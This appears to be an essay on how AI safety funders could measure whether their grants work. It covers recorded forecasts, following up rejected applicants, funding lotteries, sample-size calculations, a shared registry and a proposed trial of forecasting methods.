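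Open Philanthropy's form for recommending grants was a good start. Prieto notes that it advised investigators to look through their write-ups for expectations or worries they could turn into predictions. But each grant had its own questions, which makes grants hard to compare. A funder could add three or four standard questions for every fellowship, and similar sets for hubs and career grants.

Reviewers should each write down the probability of every outcome, with and without the grant, before they discuss an application. A colleague who hasn't read the application should choose the reference class and record its success rate.

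The record below is for a hypothetical fellowship in AI governance, which asked for $180,000 in January 2025 to train 15 people for 12 weeks. The reference class was eight earlier first-time fellowships. In five of them, at least half the fellows worked in AI safety a year later. Three reviewers gave forecasts, and the funder made the grant.

| Question | With the grant | Without it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
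| Will at least 12 fellows finish by 31 August 2025? | 90%, 85%, 80% | 30%, 20%, 10% | Yes (13) |
| Will at least 8 of the 15 work full-time in AI safety on 31 August 2026? | 70%, 60%, 50% | 55%, 40%, 25% | No (7) |
| Will at least 3 of the 15 work on AI capabilities on 31 August 2026? | 20%, 15%, 10% | 15%, 10%, 5% | No (1) |
| Will a government or AI developer adopt a fellow's work by 31 August 2028? | 25%, 15%, 5% | 10%, 5%, 0% | Not yet due |

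The job forecasts that assume no grant cover the people the fellowship would have chosen. On average, the reviewers gave a 60% chance that at least eight of them would work in AI safety if the funder made the grant, and a 40% chance if it didn't. They expected the grant to raise this chance by 20 percentage points.

A year after the fellowship ended, the scorer could trace only 13 of the 15 fellows, and seven of them worked full-time in AI safety. The funder had decided in advance to count anyone it couldn't trace as not working in the field, so the answer was no. It would have been yes if the scorer had found both missing fellows working full-time in AI safety. The funder should keep the counts as well as the yes-or-no answers, so it can see how close each result was.

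Nobody can score the forecasts of what would happen without the grant, because the fellowship received it. If the funder had rejected the application, it could have checked whether the fellowship went ahead anyway. Career grants are simpler, since the funder can look up what a rejected applicant did instead.

Someone who had no part in the grant decision should do the scoring, because investigators may settle unclear cases in their own favour. The scorer shouldn't see the forecast probabilities, and should check outcomes on the planned dates whether or not the grantee asks for more money. A second person could independently score one grant in five. If the two often disagree, the questions are too vague.

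### Why follow rejected applicants?

Between March 2022 and March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications and funded 263, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*. A fund that tracks only its grantees can't find out whether it rejected people who went on to do better than the people it funded, or how many applicants would have entered AI safety without its help. It will also underestimate how useful its scores are, because its grantees all scored fairly well.

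Spending 15 minutes searching the web for each of the 615 unfunded applications would take about 154 hours. A random sample of 100 would take 25 hours, and would be enough to estimate the share of unfunded applicants working in AI safety to within about ten percentage points, as long as the searches found nearly everyone. The funder could also search for everyone who narrowly missed getting a grant, since they are the most useful people to compare with grantees.

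Privacy law can make it hard to follow up rejected applicants if a funder doesn't plan for it early. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation commissioned a long evaluation of a scheme for unconventional research that left out rejected applicants. In *The experimental research funder's handbook*, Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of applicants (5,051) and European data protection rules. An AI safety funder could ask for permission to follow up on the application form and promise that the answer won't affect the funding decision.

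Some rejected applicants apply again on their own. In its admissions analysis, MATS recommends tracking returning applicants by their earlier cohort and result. Returning applicants did better than first-time applicants overall, but the gap was much smaller among those who reached the final stage. People who reapply are probably more determined than those who give up, so they don't represent everyone a programme rejects.

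### Comparing applicants near the funding line

Suppose 70% of a funder's grantees work in AI safety a year later, compared with 40% of the applicants it rejected. The grants may not have caused the whole gap, because the funder chose the applicants it thought were strongest. Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line would reduce this problem, because they should be much more alike.

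The Long-Term Future Fund has scored applications from −5 to +5 and, at one point, funded those that averaged more than 2.9. A funder with that system could compare the later outcomes of applicants who scored between 2.7 and 2.9 with those of applicants who scored between 2.9 and 3.1. This works only if reviewers don't raise scores to get their favourites funded, and it measures the effect of funding only for borderline applicants.

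Studies of research grants show how much the answer can depend on which outcome is measured. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, 2019) compared early-career scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health. Over the next ten years, those who missed published work with substantially more impact. Rejection may have motivated them, but it may also have driven out less determined researchers, leaving a stronger group in the comparison.

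*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes another competition, in which applicants who narrowly won later received more than twice as much funding as those who narrowly lost, partly because the losers stopped applying. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that early-career medical grants in the UK also led to more research income. It found no other difference in academic output overall, although women who won improved their citations more than women who didn't.

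An AI safety funder that judges career grants by whether people win further grants could be measuring the advantage of having won before. It would do better to record what everyone is working on, including those who have left the field.

### Lotteries among near-equal applicants

A lottery gives a cleaner comparison. Suppose a funder can afford 15 more career grants and has 30 applicants whom its reviewers can't rank, so it picks 15 at random. A year later, nine of the applicants who received grants and six of those who didn't work in AI safety. The estimated effect of the grants is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to 55.

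To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60%, the funder would need nearly 100 winners and 100 losers. Detecting a rise half as large would take almost 400 of each. A threshold comparison usually needs even more people, because it also has to allow for the difference in scores.

If 30% of the losers get money elsewhere, the 20-point gap is still a fair estimate of how much this funder's decision changed these applicants' outcomes. But it understates the effect of getting funding from any source, which would be 20/0.7, or about 29 points.

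*Reply to "Funding by Lottery"* (Casadevall and Fang, 2016) pointed out that lotteries would help show what funding does for researchers. Several research funders now use partial lotteries, in which experts first remove weak proposals, but they do so mostly to save time or reduce bias.

The Volkswagen Foundation introduced a partial lottery in 2017. After a jury picked its 15 to 20 favourite proposals, staff drew the same number again at random from all the fundable ones. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of the projects in each group led to publications. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) adds that patents and effects on careers were also very similar.

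However, the foundation made only 117 grants this way. If half came from the lottery, the true publication rates for lottery and jury selections could differ by about 18 percentage points in either direction. The result suggests that the jury's favourites weren't far better than other fundable proposals. It can't show what the money achieved, because the evaluation didn't follow any applicants who went unfunded.

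The British Academy has used a lottery to award its £10,000 research grants since 2022. About 60% of applicants pass a quality check and enter the draw. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the share of awards going to Asian or Asian British researchers rose from 11% to 17%, and that applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 a round.

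The lottery probably caused much of that increase. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change …*, used two of the academy's fellowships as a comparison and estimated the rise at about 500 people a year. (Emond works for the academy.) The academy had hoped to reduce the burden on its assessors, but they now have almost twice as many applications to check. A small AI safety fund could easily have the same problem.

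In a pilot, the Swiss National Science Foundation let panels draw lots when they couldn't decide between applicants for postdoctoral fellowships. Bendiscioli and colleagues report that only 12 of 296 proposals went into a draw, and eight of them won. A funder would learn almost nothing from comparing eight winners with four losers.

In 2024, a German foundation for university teaching held a lottery before expert review. It drew 500 of about 5,800 eligible outlines, and only the winners could submit full proposals. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach et al., 2025) estimated that this cut the cost of applying and reviewing by 68%, from €13.1 million to €4.2 million. The estimate relies partly on applicants' guesses about whether they would otherwise have written a full proposal. AI safety funders with short application forms would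 save less, and a lottery would be as likely to eliminate their best applicants as their worst.

### Are lotteries fair?

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a lottery among everyone who passes a minimum standard can reject a clearly better proposal and fund a worse one. A funder can mostly avoid this by funding the clear favourites and drawing lots only among applicants whose ranking its reviewers can't agree on. If reviewers could pick the better of two such applicants only 55% of the time, a coin toss would choose the worse one in five more pairs out of every 100.

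Applicants are divided over funding lotteries. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, a survey of applicants to a New Zealand lottery scheme, found that 25% thought drawing lots was inappropriate. Support was higher among winners, and lower for using lotteries to award other kinds of grant. In the German teaching scheme, 50% of applicants preferred the lottery and 48% preferred ordinary review, but most thought ordinary review was fairer.

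Losing a draw may still be easier to accept than losing on merit. In Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the British Academy's chief executive said rejected applicants could tell their universities they had passed the quality check and been unlucky. His evidence was anecdotal, and a reader replied that lotteries made "a mockery of the hard work" applicants put in.

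In the Volkswagen Foundation's scheme, 48% of the grantees surveyed thought a lottery could harm their reputation. The foundation didn't tell grantees whether they had been chosen by jury or by lottery, and an AI safety funder could withhold this information too.

Career grants raise a more serious concern, because an applicant may need the money for rent. A funder could instead fund everyone but decide at random who starts now and who starts in six months. This would show how much a grant speeds people up, the benefit Bryce Cai described, but not whether they would eventually have entered the field without one. The funder would have to exempt applicants who can't wait six months and leave them out of the comparison.

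Funders should not use a lottery to choose between a safe project and one that might do serious harm. Lotteries also make little sense when there is enough money for every good applicant, which could happen if AI safety funding grows faster than the number of people able to use it.

### How many forecasts are enough?

Suppose a funder says it is 90% sure of each of its forecasts, but only 75% come true. The number of forecasts it needs to discover this is roughly:

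n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the claimed success rate and p₁ the true one. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real problem. With rates of 90% and 75%, n = [(0.588 + 0.364)/0.15]², or about 40 forecasts. Smaller gaps between the two rates take many more forecasts to detect.

| Claimed success rate | True success rate | Forecasts needed |
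|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 40 |
| 90% | 80% | 85 |
| 90% | 85% | 315 |
| 70% | 60% | 170 |

Collecting 40 forecasts above 80% can take years, because grantmakers are rarely that confident. Only about 7% of Open Philanthropy's scored predictions were above 80%. If that is typical, a funder that makes 15 grants a year and records four forecasts for each will get about four such forecasts a year, and will need about ten years to collect 40. Ten funders of that size could collect 40 in a year by pooling their records. A fund that makes as many grants as the Long-Term Future Fund did in 2022–23 could collect about 70 a year on its own.

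These numbers hold only if the outcomes are independent, but one bad hire can make every forecast about a hub fail. If a funder makes three confident forecasts per grant and their outcomes have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the funder will need 40 × (1 + 2 × 0.3) = 64 confident forecasts.

Pooled records show how overconfident funders are on average, but any one funder may be more or less overconfident than that. A new funder could start by correcting its forecasts for the average overconfidence, then rely more on its own results as they come in.

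### What would a shared registry need?

Some funders already learn together. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) helps funders test their own methods, and its *AFIRE* programme runs the same experiment at several of them at once where it can. IFP, an American think tank, wants government science agencies to have research units that can see applications, review scores and results, and can require the agencies to run pilots. Nobody has that power over private AI safety donors, so a registry would have to be voluntary. Lightcone Commons might be a good place to start, because its donors already share evaluators.

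Funders would have to agree on details such as when to check on fellows and how to count those they can't find. Agreeing on which jobs count as AI safety would be harder. MATS lets its alumni decide, while Kairos decides for them. Funders could avoid this disagreement by having the registry store each person's employer, role and start date, so analysts could calculate the success rate under several definitions.

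Removing names wouldn't protect people's privacy in such a small field. By one estimate from March 2026, 30 to 60 people worldwide do AI safety grantmaking, and many of them could identify an applicant from a line like "new hub in Warsaw, rejected". Each funder should therefore keep applications and referees' comments private and share only the probabilities, decisions and outcomes. The registry could publish results only for groups of at least ten grants.

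Tom Stafford of RoRI has shown that data can be analysed without leaving the organisation. He and a colleague used 441 submissions and 1,323 reviews to test whether language models could match conference proposals to suitable reviewers. They got consent from applicants and reviewers, waited until the programme was final, and analysed everything locally (Stafford 2026, *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders*).

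The registry would still need a way to recognise the same applicant at two funders, or it would miss people who were rejected by one funder but funded by another. A trusted outsider could hold the list of names and give each person a code. Reviewers shouldn't see other funders' decisions before making their own forecasts, because one mistaken rejection could lead to several more.

### A trial of three forecasting methods

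UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, is leading participation in a RoRI study of whether staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed. Stafford calls the study a "shadow experiment" because it doesn't change how the funders treat the proposals. RoRI is recruiting funding schemes that will finish by the end of 2026.

AI safety funders could use the same approach to compare ordinary forecasts with reference classes and pre-mortems:

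1. Several funders contribute a total of 200 new grants. They don't see the trial's forecasts until they have made their decisions.
2. The organisers recruit 60 reviewers, who all forecast the same ten old grants in their usual way. This measures how good they are to begin with.
3. The organisers assign the reviewers at random to three groups of 20. One group makes ordinary forecasts, one gets the success rate of a reference class, and one spends ten minutes on a pre-mortem before forecasting.
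4. Each reviewer forecasts 20 of the new grants, so every grant gets two forecasts from each group. All reviewers have 30 minutes per grant, so that no method wins just because it took longer.
5. A year after each grant starts, someone who doesn't know what the reviewers predicted scores the outcome.

The main measure would be each group's average Brier score on one standard question. The organisers should also compare AUCs, because a reference class might make reviewers less optimistic without helping them pick better grants. Stafford's definition of an experiment includes announcing the main measure and analysis in advance, and committing to share the results however they turn out.

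Is 200 grants enough? If two methods' forecasts typically differ by about ten percentage points, their squared errors on a grant will typically differ by about 0.10. Detecting an average improvement of 0.02 would then take:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10/0.02)² = 196 grants

An improvement of 0.02 is about what the Good Judgment Project's training would achieve at Open Philanthropy's level of accuracy. Differences in skill between reviewers would somewhat increase the number of grants needed. If a pre-mortem improved scores by only 0.008, as it did on average for AI forecasters, the trial would need more than 1,200 grants. A null result would therefore rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Reviewers in this trial would also do their pre-mortems alone, so the trial might miss the main benefit of a method designed for teams.

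The 1,200 forecasts on new grants would take 600 hours. At $75 an hour, they would cost $45,000, or about 0.6% of the value of 200 grants of $40,000 each.

No AI safety funder seems to have announced a trial like this. But managers at the Long-Term Future Fund said they were working on retrospective evaluations of their career grants, preferably with outside groups, and expected to publish them eventually. The fund is now closing, so its successor may have to finish them.

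### Should funders use formal criteria?

Some applicants want funders to go further and publish a scoring system. In 2025, the head of a US advocacy group for AI safety policy argued that the field's main funders applied no formal criteria to most governance applications and relied on their staff's instincts. He wanted them to list their criteria, award points for each, and explain in writing any decision that went against the total. He had a personal stake, since these funders had turned his group down and it had run out of money.

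The grantmakers he spoke to weren't persuaded. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said, wrongly, that no functional fund had formal criteria; many foundations and government programmes publish them. The manager also said that the fund deliberately chose people with different principles. Another thought cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate correctly that funders mostly had to rely on their best judgement.

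The funders' evaluations were partly formal. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations but weighed them "holistically", and the Long-Term Future Fund scored each application but didn't publish a guide to what earned a high score.

Neither side showed that its approach picked better grants. Points systems can make decisions easier to explain, but the Nigerian business-plan judges used scores and still couldn't predict which firms would succeed. A funder could test a points system by having reviewers fill in a points table and also give an overall judgement, then checking which better predicted the outcomes.

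### The costs of measurement

Published targets can also distort what grantees do. One grantmaker feared that if funders counted meetings with members of Congress, groups would schedule hundreds of useless ones. The critic suggested scoring the quality of the meetings too, which would help but make the form longer. Funders could compromise by publishing their general criteria while keeping the exact forecast questions private and separate from renewal decisions. Grantees would then know what the funder values but have less reason to chase a particular number.

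Staff time may be a bigger obstacle. If three reviewers spend half an hour each on a grant and a scorer spends an hour and a half, each grant takes three hours. The Long-Term Future Fund made 263 grants in a year, which would take 789 hours, or about 20 weeks of full-time work. Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, has said that a shortage of grantmaking capacity held back its funding for technical AI safety. If investigators did all the measuring themselves, the field could lose more good grants because of the time spent than it would gain from the data.

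The funder could instead hire an evaluator. The Volkswagen Foundation's evaluation cost about 1.5% of the money it gave out. The same share of the Long-Term Future Fund's $9.1 million that year would have been about $137,000, which could pay for a full-time evaluator. A funder that makes only five grants a year could keep to two questions and one reviewer per grant, and use the registry for scoring.

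Small grantees shouldn't have to write long reports. Someone with a $40,000 career grant could answer three questions once a year, and the scorer could look up the rest. Paying grantees and rejected applicants $50 to reply would probably be cheaper than repeatedly following up with them.

Some evidence will come too late to be useful. The British Academy has extended its lottery to 2028 because three years was too short to judge grants that can last two years. AI safety is changing much faster than the humanities, and a fellowship that worked well in 2027 might suit nobody in 2032. Funders could start with outcomes they can check within a year, such as whether a hub opened or a fellow found a job, and follow only a random sample of projects for longer. A funder that began recording forecasts in January 2027 would have its first one-year results in early 2028, in time for that year's decisions.
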